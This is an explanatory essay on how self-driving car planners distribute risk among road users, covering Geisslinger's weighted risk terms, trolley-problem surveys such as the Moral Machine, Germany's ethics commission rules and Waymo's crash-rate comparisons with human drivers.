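For a valid trajectory, the planner adds a risk cost to its costs for progress and comfort. The risk cost has four terms. For *n* road users with risks *R*₁ to *R*ₙ, they are:

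- Total risk: *T* = (*R*₁ + … + *R*ₙ) / *n*. This is the mean, so that a busy street does not automatically score worse than an empty one.
- Equality: *E* is the average difference in risk between two road users, taken over all pairs.
- The worst-off: *W* = (the largest *H*)^*γ*. This looks only at the greatest possible harm and ignores its probability. The exponent *γ* is at least 1 and brings the harm down to a scale similar to that of the risks.
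- Responsibility: *P* = *r*₁*R*₁ + … + *r*ₙ*R*ₙ. Each *r* runs from 0 to just under 1 and measures how far that road user is responsible for the danger.

Geisslinger uses small examples to show why none of the first three principles is enough alone. Minimising total risk would mean giving one person a 50 per cent chance of the worst possible harm (1.0) and another person no risk, rather than giving both a 50 per cent chance of a harm of 0.6. Equalising risk would mean choosing certain disaster for two people over a slight risk to one of them. Protecting the worst-off would mean accepting certain harms of 0.6 and 0.5 rather than two 50 per cent chances of a harm of 1.0, even though the certain harms carry a higher total risk. A European expert group had also recommended combining several principles.

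The planner combines the terms as follows:

*J* = *w*₁*T* + *w*₂*E* + *w*₃*W* − (*w*₁ / *n*)*P*

The 2022 preprint has a misprint here. Its last term repeats the total-risk term instead of using the responsibility term described in the text, so the two would cancel out. The version above is from Geisslinger's dissertation, which also divides the last weight by *n*. With the division, a road user with an *r* of 0.5 counts for half as much in the total. Without it, in a scene with three road users, anyone with an *r* above a third would count negatively, and the planner could lower the total-risk part of its cost by putting that person in more danger.

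### A choice between two trajectories

Suppose a car has two trajectories to choose from, with these invented risks:

| Trajectory | Passenger | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Mean risk | Equality term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 | 1 | 2.67 | 3.33 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.00 | 0 |

Under A, the three pairwise differences in risk are 5, 5 and 0, which average 3.33. A is better by 0.33 on mean risk, and B is better by 3.33 on equality. If the planner uses only these two terms, it chooses B once the weight on equality is more than a tenth of the weight on mean risk. Someone who cares even slightly about equality should therefore accept a little more total risk to stop the cyclist carrying three-quarters of it.

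But the equality term can also favour making some people worse off without benefiting anyone. Suppose trajectory C has risks of 1, 3 and 3. Trajectory B is worse for the passenger and no better for anyone else. B's mean risk is 0.67 higher than C's and its equality term is 1.33 lower, so the planner ranks B above C if the equality term has more than half the weight of mean risk. If it has less than half, the two terms together can never favour such a change, however many road users there are. Geisslinger and colleagues gave the terms equal weights in their first simulations, which exceeds the one-half limit.

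### Choosing the weights

Geisslinger later took the weights from an online survey. In each of nine questions, respondents chose one of two ways to spread risk between two strangers. The idea of having them judge from outside comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who proposed that people should choose fair rules as if they didn't know their own position in society. Each answer excludes some combinations of weights. Choosing B over A in the example above would exclude any equality weight below a tenth of the weight on mean risk.

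Across 247 usable responses, the average weights were 53.5 per cent for total risk, 34.7 per cent for the worst-off and 11.7 per cent for equality. Some combination of the three could reproduce all nine of a respondent's answers in 80.6 per cent of cases, compared with about 7 per cent if people had answered at random.

The three terms describe the respondents' judgements fairly well, but the averages are a weak basis for programming a car. Most respondents were men and most were German, and the largest age group was 20 to 30. They also disagreed widely, so the average is a compromise that many of them might reject. Geisslinger acknowledges this and suggests asking people which settings they would accept instead of which they prefer.

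A larger survey would still not produce neutral weights. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) points out that road users, policymakers and others may rank safety, legality, efficiency and social norms differently. Himmelreich regards this as a political problem more than a moral one, because people who will keep disagreeing need a shared rule. The disagreement is not a reason for engineers to leave the weights out, because a planner with no term for other people's risk in effect gives that risk a weight of zero.

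### Results from 2,000 simulated scenarios

The researchers tested their ethical planner on 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, an open collection of simulated traffic scenes. Some scenarios come from recordings of real traffic, and others were written to be dangerous. They compared the planner with a "selfish" one that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard one that did not consider risk explicitly. In the first run, with equal weights, the ethical planner's highest risks to pedestrians and cyclists were much lower than the selfish planner's, while the highest risks to the car were similar.

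Geisslinger then repeated the test with the survey weights and tried three of the terms alone. The table shows the total harm scores from all the simulated crashes. "Everyone outside" includes pedestrians and cyclists.

| What the planner minimised | The car itself | Everyone outside | Pedestrians and cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explicit risk | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| The car's own risk | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
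| Total risk | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Harm to the worst-off | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| All three, survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |

Compared with the selfish planner, the combined planner cut harm to pedestrians and cyclists by 56 per cent and raised harm to the car by about 6 per cent. Harm to people in other vehicles also rose, from 3.16 to 4.23 (calculated by subtracting the table's columns).

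However, minimising total risk alone protected pedestrians and cyclists almost as well, at 1.58, and produced the lowest total risk. Most of their protection in this test therefore came from counting their risk at all, and the equality and worst-off terms added little. Equality alone protected them best but put the car at much higher risk. The worst-off term did badly alone, perhaps because a planner that ignores probability can prioritise avoiding crashes that are unlikely to happen.

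When Geisslinger compared the trajectories of different planners, the differences were often hard to notice within one scenario, even though the totals across scenarios differed a lot. This is good evidence for the worry about lane position, since a passenger or safety inspector who rode in two cars with different planners might not be able to tell which planner was selfish.

Adding a ceiling on risk reduced the combined planner's total harm further, from 15.21 with no ceiling to 12.00 with a ceiling of one in 100,000. Harm rose to 12.73 when the ceiling was ten times stricter. This rise is probably an artifact of the simulation, in which the other vehicles followed fixed paths and could not react, so they could run into a car that slowed down for safety.

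For the same reason, the researchers could not test the responsibility term. The totals also come from a few crashes in unusually hard scenes, so they are weak evidence of injury rates on real streets. In February 2023 the researchers' university, TUM (2023), announced that they would test the software on the road in a research vehicle called EDGAR.

### Risk from other people's positions

A self-driving car's planner chooses the car's next move, but the people around the car don't know what it will be. If the car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and then pulls in ahead, the planner may rate this as safe because it has measured the gap, but the other driver gets an unpleasant surprise and may react badly.

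In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (February 2026) included this difference in a planner. For each nearby road user, their software estimates one risk from the car's perspective and another from the road user's. The second estimate accounts for how well that road user can predict the car. The researchers compared an egoistic planner, which minimised only the first risk, with an altruistic planner, which minimised only the second, and a collective planner, which minimised the average of the two.

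Across 683 simulated scenarios, the collective planner reduced the estimated risk to every other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent compared with the egoistic planner, while the car's own risk rose by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent. The altruistic planner had the worst overall result because it put the car in much more danger without consistently making others much safer.

The car lost little time by considering others. In the 547 T-junction scenarios, the collective planner often let another vehicle pass before turning, yet it travelled about 52 metres on average, almost the same as the egoistic planner. In the merging scenarios, it travelled slightly farther than the egoistic planner when others could predict it well. In that case, it took a narrow gap that it would have avoided if others had been less certain what it was doing.

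These percentages describe estimated risk, not injuries, and the researchers set the other road users' uncertainty by hand. A real car would have to work out whether a driver had noticed it, and models that do this are still at an early stage.

Tolksdorf and colleagues also rightly criticise the earlier planner of Geisslinger and colleagues for ignoring differences in how well road users can predict each other. Their criticism that it ignores differences in how badly a collision would hurt road users is unfair, because its harm formula gives a cyclist and a car passenger very different scores.

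They also summarise an objection from Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that these can directly oppose one another. Conflict between the terms is less of a problem, because the weights are meant to settle it. The point about context is stronger, because Rawls wrote about the basic institutions of a society, and his concern for the worst-off does not obviously justify a car ignoring probability several times a second.

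### Safe distances and ranked rules

Engineers can avoid some of these trade-offs by giving the car fixed rules. The best-known set is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, published in 2017 by researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. It defines minimum distances that a car must keep so that it doesn't cause a crash as long as others behave within stated assumptions. The minimum gap to the vehicle ahead is:

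*d* = *v*₁*t* + ½*at*² + (*v*₁ + *at*)² / 2*b*₁ − *v*₂² / 2*b*₂

The car behind travels at *v*₁ and the one in front at *v*₂. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can, at *b*₂, while the rear car accelerates at *a* for its whole reaction time *t* and then brakes only gently, at *b*₁. Suppose both cars travel at 15 metres a second (54 km/h), and the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² for a reaction time of half a second. If the rear car then brakes at 4 m/s² and the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the gap must be at least 25.7 metres. If engineers assume that the front car never brakes harder than 6 m/s², 21 metres is enough.

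That assumption about someone else's brakes changes the distance by nearly five metres, so the rule still contains a judgement about acceptable risk. Salem, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving*, argue that specifying a car's behaviour always involves assumptions and that developers should write them down. The engineering standard IEEE 2846 lists a minimum set of assumptions about how other road users move, but leaves regulators or manufacturers to refine them.

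A distance rule is much easier to check than a weight, because an investigator can measure the gap after a crash and compare it with the minimum. But between the lorry and the cyclist, the rule only sets a minimum gap on each side. If the lane has room to spare, it doesn't determine who should get the extra space. Geisslinger also mentions early findings that planners based only on responsibility may put avoiding blame ahead of avoiding crashes. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety partly guards against this by requiring a car to avoid a crash whenever it can do so without causing another.

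Engineers can rank a car's rules by importance. The planner then compares trajectories on the top rule and moves down the list only to break ties. Goodall repeats an example from the philosopher Patrick Lin in which a fallen branch blocks the lane. A car that may never cross a double yellow line waits until somebody clears the branch. If avoiding collisions ranks first, making progress second and staying on the car's side of the line third, it goes round the branch when the other lane is clear.

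Strict ranking can produce absurd results in closer cases, because no gain on a lower-ranked criterion can make up for even the smallest loss on the top one. If mean risk ranks above equality, A beats B in the earlier example even though its mean risk is only 0.33 lower and the cyclist's risk is twice as high. If equality ranks first, B would win even if everyone's risk under it were 100. Engineers can soften this by treating small differences as ties. With a tolerance of 0.5 on mean risk, A and B are tied, and B then wins on equality. But the tolerance works much like a weight and needs just as much justification.

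The methods work best together. Fixed minimum distances and a ceiling on each person's risk would exclude the worst trajectories, and the car would then use weights to choose among the rest. In the example, a ceiling of 5 excludes A whatever the weights are. Regulators could check the limits directly, and disagreements about weights would matter less because the car would have fewer trajectories to choose from.

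### Rough estimates of harm

How fairly a planner divides risk depends on how accurate its estimates are. If the cyclist's risk on trajectory A is really 7 instead of 6, the two trajectories have the same mean risk, and any weight on equality favours B. An error of this size is plausible in a harm model that lacks data on how many people are in an approaching car or what safety equipment it has.

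Some errors in estimating risk are likely to favour one group over another. Leaving out age prevents the planner from valuing a young person's life above an old person's, but it also makes the planner underestimate how badly an impact would hurt a frail pedestrian. Geisslinger's collision probabilities account for uncertainty about where people will go, but not for errors in detecting them, such as the higher miss rate for children.

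The main computational difficulty is estimating risk and responsibility. Assessing them more than doubled the time Geisslinger's planner spent on each trajectory. Nearly all the extra work went into these estimates, and calculating the ethical cost terms accounted for only about 0.1 per cent of it.

Because estimates of harm are rough, a car should leave wide margins around people who would be badly hurt in a collision. It should still estimate harm, since in the simulations the standard planner, which did not, caused nearly twice as much harm as the combined planner.

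### Giving less weight to people who break the rules

The responsibility term reduces the weight given to a road user who creates danger by breaking a traffic rule. The planner works out every place the person could physically and legally reach, and treats them as responsible for a possible collision outside that area. Geisslinger and colleagues argue that this is fairer to people who follow the rules and discourages pedestrians from stepping out and relying on the car to stop.

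The discount can change who bears the risk. Suppose the cyclist in the earlier example has broken a rule and the planner sets *r* to 0.5. The discounted mean risk is then 1.67 for A and 2.5 for B, so the planner chooses B only if the weight on equality is more than a quarter of the weight on mean risk, compared with a tenth without the discount. In the survey, it was a little over a fifth. With those weights, and leaving out the worst-off term, the planner chooses B if the cyclist has obeyed the rules and A if the cyclist has broken one. Choosing A instead of B doubles the cyclist's risk from 3 to 6.

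That cyclist might be eight years old. Salem and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a child crosses outside the marked area, believing that cars have to stop. The discount can't deter a child who has never heard of it, and the planner can't make an exception for children because it is designed to ignore age. Goodall argues that a self-driving car should protect people who are at fault as well as its own occupants. Geisslinger and colleagues concede that their planner could not tell a careless pedestrian from one running for their life.

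The simplest solution is to set *r* to zero for everyone on foot or on a bicycle and apply the discount only between motor vehicles. Some people would then take advantage of the cars' caution, but this would usually just cause a delay. This rule would also fit another part of the researchers' design, which gives motor vehicles a small amount of responsibility however well they behave, because their mass makes the road more dangerous.

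### Planners without visible weights

An end-to-end network may have no readable weight on risk, but outsiders can still measure how it divides risk between people. Researchers could use the method from Geisslinger's survey, which estimated people's weights from their choices. They would give the planner many simulated scenes and record which trajectory it picks. If it consistently chose trajectories like B over ones like A, it would be acting as though its weight on equality were more than a tenth of its weight on mean risk. Its choices might not fit any single set of weights, which would also be useful to know. Developers can also add a separate check that rejects any trajectory from the network that breaks a minimum distance or a risk ceiling.

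A test on a closed track would need even less access to the software. Testers could have the car pass a dummy cyclist many times, with a lorry in the next lane on half of the runs, and measure how much closer the car passes to the cyclist when the lorry is there.

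## What should a car do when it cannot avoid a collision?

Sometimes every trajectory open to a car leads to a collision, and its planner must choose among them. The best-known model for such a choice is the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. Most people think the driver of a runaway tram should divert it, killing one person instead of five. Judith Jarvis Thomson later imagined stopping the tram by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people reject this, although it would also kill one person to save five. The problem is to explain the difference between the two cases.

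Writers on self-driving cars replace the tram with a car, and often put a passenger in the place of the person on the side track. In an example from Himmelreich, someone suddenly appears in front of a car near a tunnel, and the car can either run that person over or swerve into the tunnel wall and kill its passenger. Smith (2015), in *Slow Down That Runaway Ethical Trolley*, recalls using a similar case in early 2012 to argue that such design questions do not always have one right answer, and that engineers should not presume to know the right answer.

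### Goodall's crash algorithms

Even a car with perfect sensors and instant reactions can face a collision it cannot avoid, so it still needs a rule for crashing. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) gives the example of a car waiting at a red light, boxed in on all sides, while a distracted lorry driver approaches from behind.

His main example takes place on a two-lane bridge, where an oncoming bus suddenly veers into the car's lane. The car has three options:

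- It can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash but involves no other vehicle.
- It can hit the bus head-on, which causes a moderate crash for both vehicles.
- It can try to squeeze past on the right. This works if the bus returns to its lane, which is unlikely, and otherwise causes a severe crash for both.

Goodall suggests a simple formula for comparing them:

*f*(*X*) = Σ *s*(*x*) × *P*(*x* | *X*)

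Here *X* is a trajectory, *x* is one of its possible outcomes, *s* is the severity of that outcome and *P* is its probability if the car takes that trajectory. Suppose engineers score a severe crash as 10 for each vehicle and a moderate one as 4, and the bus has a 20 per cent chance of correcting itself (the numbers are invented). Driving off the bridge scores 10, hitting the bus head-on scores 8 and trying to squeeze past it scores 16, so the car hits the bus. If the engineers had scored a moderate crash as 6, the head-on crash would score 12 and the car would drive off the bridge. Counting people instead of vehicles could change the answer again, and the car may not have data on how many people are on the bus.

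Minimising harm in this way can also penalise people for being careful. A car that had to hit one of two motorcyclists would hit the one wearing a helmet, because that rider is more likely to survive. Goodall thinks many people would find this unfair, so he proposes developing crash algorithms in three phases.

In the first phase, engineers, lawyers and ethicists agree on public rules that few people would dispute, such as preferring property damage to injury and injury to death, and protecting vulnerable road users first. If two options would cause similar injuries, a separate safety score decides between them. If the rules conflict or don't cover the situation, the car brakes and takes evasive action. In the second phase, a neural network learns from people who have rated possible actions in simulated and recorded crashes, taking as much time as they need. The network must still follow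 the rules from the first phase. In the third phase, the system also has to explain its decisions in ordinary language, so that people can find and correct bad reasoning.

The first phase is the most useful, because anyone can read the rules and object to them. The second depends heavily on whose ratings the network learns from. The third would help only if the explanation matched what produced the decision, and Goodall admits that some of a network's decisions cannot be accurately expressed as a rule.

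### Cars that people approve of but would not buy

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran six online surveys of Americans for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), which *Science* published in 2016. In the first, 76 per cent of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Support depended on how many pedestrians would be saved. In a second survey of 451 people, only 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

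Participants were much less keen to own a car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more lives, though on average they still rated the sacrifice as moral. The third survey asked 259 people to imagine riding with a family member and to rate how likely they were to buy each type of car, on a scale up to 100. The median was 19 for the self-sacrificing car and 50 for one that always protected its passengers. People would thus like others to buy the self-sacrificing car but would rather buy the protective one themselves, which the researchers call a social dilemma.

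A government could settle the matter by requiring all cars to minimise deaths. But in the sixth survey, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car fell from 59 without such a regulation to 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues worry that the rule could therefore lead to more deaths by delaying safer cars. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that self-driving cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year and the rule would prevent 5 more a year. If the rule delayed the cars by a year, it would take 200 years to make up for the 1,000 deaths that the cars would have prevented.

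The surveys are better evidence that the conflict exists than of how large it is. Participants earned 25 cents each for answering questions about a product that nobody could buy, and the researchers warn that opinion may shift. Robotaxis also change the situation, because a company buys the car and chooses its software, while a passenger hires it for one trip and probably never learns what it would do in an unavoidable collision. The temptation to favour passengers remains, but mostly for the company.

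### The Moral Machine

In June 2016 a team that included the same three researchers opened a website called the Moral Machine. It showed visitors an accident in which a self-driving car had to kill one of two groups, and asked them to choose the outcome they preferred. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

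Each session had 13 accidents. One was completely random, and the other 12 tested six factors, with two accidents for each: gender, age, fitness, social status, species (humans or pets) and the number of lives. The software also varied at random whether the car had to swerve to save a group, whether its members were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. For each factor, the researchers could then calculate how much more often people spared one kind of character than the other, averaged over the other variations.

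The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters had a 49 percentage point higher chance of being spared than old ones, or about 75 per cent against 25 in a straight choice between the two. People had weaker preferences for sparing women, fit people and those of higher status. Respondents' own age, income, education, gender, politics and religion made little difference.

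Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters:

| Cluster | Examples | How its preferences stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America, much of Europe | – |
| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia | Weaker preference for sparing the young and people of higher status |
| Southern | Latin America, France | Stronger preference for sparing the young, women and fit people; weaker preference for humans over pets |

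People in countries with greater economic inequality treated rich and poor characters less equally. That should worry anyone who wants to use such results to program cars, because the preference may simply reflect the inequality people live with.

The sample is very large, but visitors chose to take part, so it doesn't represent any country's population. The researchers say policymakers should not treat the results as the final word. A smaller experiment in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017) supports the finding on numbers. People driving in virtual reality generally spared as many characters as possible.

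### What people choose when they can refuse to discriminate

Visitors to the Moral Machine could not say that a person's gender or status should make no difference. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this mattered by surveying 2,352 people in Britain and the United States. Some participants had to choose which of two groups to save, while others could also choose to treat both groups equally. Of those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent would save women, but when equal treatment was an option, 97.9 per cent chose it.

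Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, object that the wording made the third option, equal treatment, more attractive because only the first two options mentioned killing somebody. Bigman and Gray had used a less flattering wording in a second survey, and support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

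The reply also includes new data from 585,531 Moral Machine users, who set sliders to show how much each factor should matter. The middle position, which meant equal treatment, was the most common choice for gender, fitness and social status. But most users still favoured the young and people who crossed legally. Each slider started at a position estimated from the user's earlier choices, which may have biased their answers towards those choices.

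Equal treatment also does not settle which way a car should steer if, for example, it must hit either a man or a woman. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) therefore gave 102 participants a third option that named one of three rules: stay on course, choose at random or alternate between the two kinds of victim. Staying on course was the most popular, and participants chose it 76 per cent of the time it was available. The table compares how many people chose the impartial option in the three surveys.

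| Wording of the impartial option | Gender | Social status | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat both groups equally (Bigman and Gray, first survey) | 97.9% | – | 77.3% |
| Choose whom to kill without considering personal features (Bigman and Gray, second survey) | 92.6% | 84.7% | 61.1% |
| Stay on course, choose at random or alternate (Paulo and colleagues) | 89.5% | 73.5% | 41.2% |

The preference for saving women largely disappears however researchers phrase the alternative, so it is weak evidence of how people want cars to behave. The preference for saving the young is more persistent, but its strength depends on the question. A regulator could cite one of these surveys to show that most people want cars to ignore age, and another to show the opposite.

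Researchers nevertheless use the original results to evaluate other machines. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) scores language models by how closely their choices match average human preferences on all nine factors. A model can therefore score lower for ignoring social status, even though most people say a car should ignore it.

### Germany's rules on choosing between victims

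Germany's transport minister appointed a commission to write ethical rules for these cars. Its members included a former constitutional judge, a Catholic bishop, philosophers, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published 20 rules, and the government adopted a plan to implement them that August, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*.

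Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property, which agrees with the surveys. For unavoidable accidents, Rule 9 strictly prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental condition. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, although it allows that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". Under the same rule, people who help create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who do not.

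The conflict with the Moral Machine is clearest on age. Most visitors would save a child over a pensioner, which rule 9 forbids a car to do. The website collected people's choices between victims, while the commission asked what a state may allow a manufacturer to program under a constitution that protects each person's dignity. On that view, a large majority for sparing the young cannot justify programming cars to favour them, just as a majority could not justify sparing one race over another.

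There is a reasonable argument for treating age differently from race or gender. Everyone who grows old was once young, so a rule that favoured children would give each person the same protection over a whole life. But people who are already old would face the added risk without having had the benefit, and a car would have to estimate age correctly in a fraction of a second. The prohibition on using age also reduces children's protection less than it seems to, because it applies only once an accident is unavoidable, so a car can still slow down near a school.

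The commission's position on minimising casualties is harder to follow. It relies on a 2006 judgment about shooting down hijacked aircraft, in which Germany's constitutional court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save other potential victims. A commission member interviewed in TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* explains that the people on such a plane are identifiable, whereas nobody knows in advance whom a general program will harm. The commission compares such a program to compulsory vaccination, which is in everyone's interest beforehand even though it harms a few people. It therefore accepts programming that reduces casualties if the programming lowers every road user's risk equally.

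That condition is difficult to meet. A car that always steered towards the smaller group would lower the risk for people who usually travel in groups but could raise it for those who usually walk alone. The car would also carry out its general program on a particular street, where the person it steered towards would be as identifiable as a passenger on the plane. The commission rejects sacrificing one person to save several, and says it could not fully agree on cases where all the possible victims are already in imminent danger. Its explanation is stricter than the account given by Awad and colleagues, who describe the rules as leaving open whether to sacrifice the few for the many.

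### Are trolley cases any use?

Critics say that these cases involve too much certainty. In the Moral Machine, there was no doubt about who everyone was or exactly who would die. Suppose a car is heading for five people, and braking hard would leave each with a 10 per cent chance of death, while swerving would have a 90 per cent chance of killing one person on the pavement. The expected number of deaths is 0.5 if the car brakes and 0.9 if it swerves, so someone who would divert the tram should want the car to stay in its lane.

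The example also shows why the simplified case is still useful. The example relies on the principle that more deaths are worse, and a case with certain outcomes is the clearest way to test whether people accept that principle. Bonnefon and colleagues tested it this way by varying the number of pedestrians and keeping everything else the same. A verdict about the tram can also be a premise in an argument about a car, even though it does not transfer directly. Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, assumes that it is right to divert the tram, yet concludes that a car should not swerve if that puts others at risk.

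Another objection is that a car with enough time and control to select a victim could usually have braked. Himmelreich argues that, given technical limits, the assumptions behind trolley cases are in tension with one another. A car travelling at 50 km/h that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s² stops in about 19 metres. If someone steps out 15 metres ahead, the car hits them at about 29 km/h. Swerving would use some of the tyres' grip, leaving less for braking. The more important decision was how fast to approach a place where someone might step out, and that decision is part of the ordinary sharing of risk. The commission's rule 5 similarly requires cars to drive so that dilemmas don't arise.

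This rules out many of the scenarios pictured in the surveys, including those in which the brakes have failed but the sensors and steering still work perfectly. Goodall's bus scenario remains, because the car on the bridge did nothing wrong and slowing down earlier would not have kept the bus in its lane.

The objection that the question is political is stronger, and it also applies to the weights in ordinary driving. Even so, whoever has the authority to set the rule needs to know the options and the arguments for each. The German commission used a trolley case for this purpose, in which a car on a hillside road must either go over the cliff or hit children playing ahead. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, also rejects the argument that such cases are about the wrong question. Philosophers still disagree about how much the comparison with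 trolley cases helps, according to Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*.

Finally, these cases may be too rare to deserve the attention. Zenzic, a British organisation that promotes self-driving vehicles, warns in *The Trolley Problem* that obsessing over them could seriously harm the potential safety gains. Bonnefon and colleagues reply that unlikely events will happen once millions of cars are on the road, and that the software needs some rule for them anyway. Both points are right, but the need for a rule is no reason to make it elaborate.

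Crash records from human drivers can't show how rare dilemmas are in which every option would hurt someone. As Awad and colleagues note, drivers who die cannot report that they faced a dilemma, and survivors may not have realised it. The fatal Uber crash in Tempe was a different kind of case, because the software had misclassified the pedestrian. A self-driving car could provide better evidence than a human driver if its log kept the trajectories the planner considered and rejected. Investigators could then check whether every available trajectory would have hurt someone.

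Until there is such evidence, the most defensible rule is that the car should brake as hard as it can, leave its lane only if doing so puts nobody else at risk, and ignore who the people in front of it are. This is close to Lawlor's conclusion and to the option participants preferred in the survey by Paulo and colleagues. The rule would occasionally allow more deaths than swerving with perfect information, but it would also stop a car from driving onto a pavement because it had misclassified a reflection as five people.

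## How safe must the cars be before they share public roads?

Before allowing self-driving cars on public roads, a regulator could require them to be safer than the average driver, safer than a careful and competent driver, or free of any serious failure that the company could have avoided. Waymo has strong evidence that its cars are safer than the average driver on ordinary streets in the cities where it has driven most. There is less evidence on whether they meet the stricter standards, and most other companies publish too little for outsiders to judge their cars by any of the three.

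### What each standard permits

Beating the average driver is easier than it sounds, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. To use invented numbers, suppose sober, attentive drivers crash once per million miles, while drunk drivers cover 5 per cent of all miles and crash ten times as often. The average is then 1.45 crashes per million miles. A self-driving car that crashes 1.3 times per million miles would beat that average, even though it crashes 30 per cent more often than a sober, attentive driver. It would prevent crashes if its passengers would otherwise have driven home drunk, but add to them if they would otherwise have taken a taxi with a sober, attentive driver.

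The careful-driver standard rules out that car, but it permits crashes that no good driver could have prevented, such as a lorry running into the back of a car waiting at a red light.

A standard of no avoidable serious failures focuses on particular faults rather than crash rates. A car could crash far less often than any human driver and still fail this standard because it keeps doing one dangerous thing that its engineers could fix. Taken literally, the standard would ban every car, because any car could avoid some crashes by driving more slowly. A workable version would require the company to search for serious hazards before launch. If a new hazard appeared later, the company would have to keep its cars out of the conditions that trigger it until engineers had fixed it.

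In January 2026 a Waymo hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, California, at drop-off time, causing minor injuries. The car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before the impact, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone began 40 feet away. Waymo calculated that a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph, according to the law blog Legal Examiner. An impact at that speed carries more than five times as much energy as one at 6 mph, so the car seems to have done well once the child appeared. But a careful driver might have approached a school at drop-off time more slowly and stopped before reaching the child, so the car may still have fallen short of the careful-driver standard.

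### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crash rates with estimates for human drivers covering the same distance in the same places:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
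| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The cars had about 180 crashes that caused injuries, where human drivers would have had more than 1,000. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93 per cent less common, those that injured cyclists were 86 per cent less common, and those that injured motorcyclists were 82 per cent less common.

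Waymo estimates the human rate from police records of passenger vehicles that crashed in the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways and divides the count by the miles people drove on the remaining roads. It then gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. The resulting human injury rate is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Crashes are more common late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because the mileage data don't record it.

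Waymo also corrects the crash rate for human drivers to include injury crashes that people never report. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, estimates that police don't hear about 32 per cent of injury crashes, so Waymo in effect counts every 68 reported crashes as 100. Self-driving companies, by contrast, must report every crash in which anyone alleges an injury. Without the correction, the reduction would be about 74 per cent instead of 82, so the main result doesn't depend on it.

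The fair human benchmark for a fleet's crash rate is crashed vehicles per mile, because a fleet's record counts each of its own vehicles that crashes. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but involves two crashed vehicles, and police records contain about 1.8 crashed vehicles for every crash. Using crashes per mile as the human figure can therefore make a fleet look nearly twice as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as it is.

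Both sides of the comparison ignore fault, which avoids arguments about blame but means the rates reflect how often other people run into the cars as well as how well the cars drive. The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't qualified for freeways onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in a traffic lane. Understanding AI reports that an SUV tried to drive around it and collided with a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto a road below. The 82 per cent figure excludes that crash, both because it happened on a freeway and because nobody hit the Waymo. Police data also leave out such crashes for human drivers, but cars that stop in unexpected places may cause more of them than people do.

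### Checks by other researchers

The method comes from peer-reviewed studies by Waymo's own researchers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts that in 2024 they found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes and 55 per cent fewer police-reported crashes over 7.1 million miles. A year later they extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash, and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at junctions. Waymo publishes the data behind its results, so outsiders can repeat the calculations.

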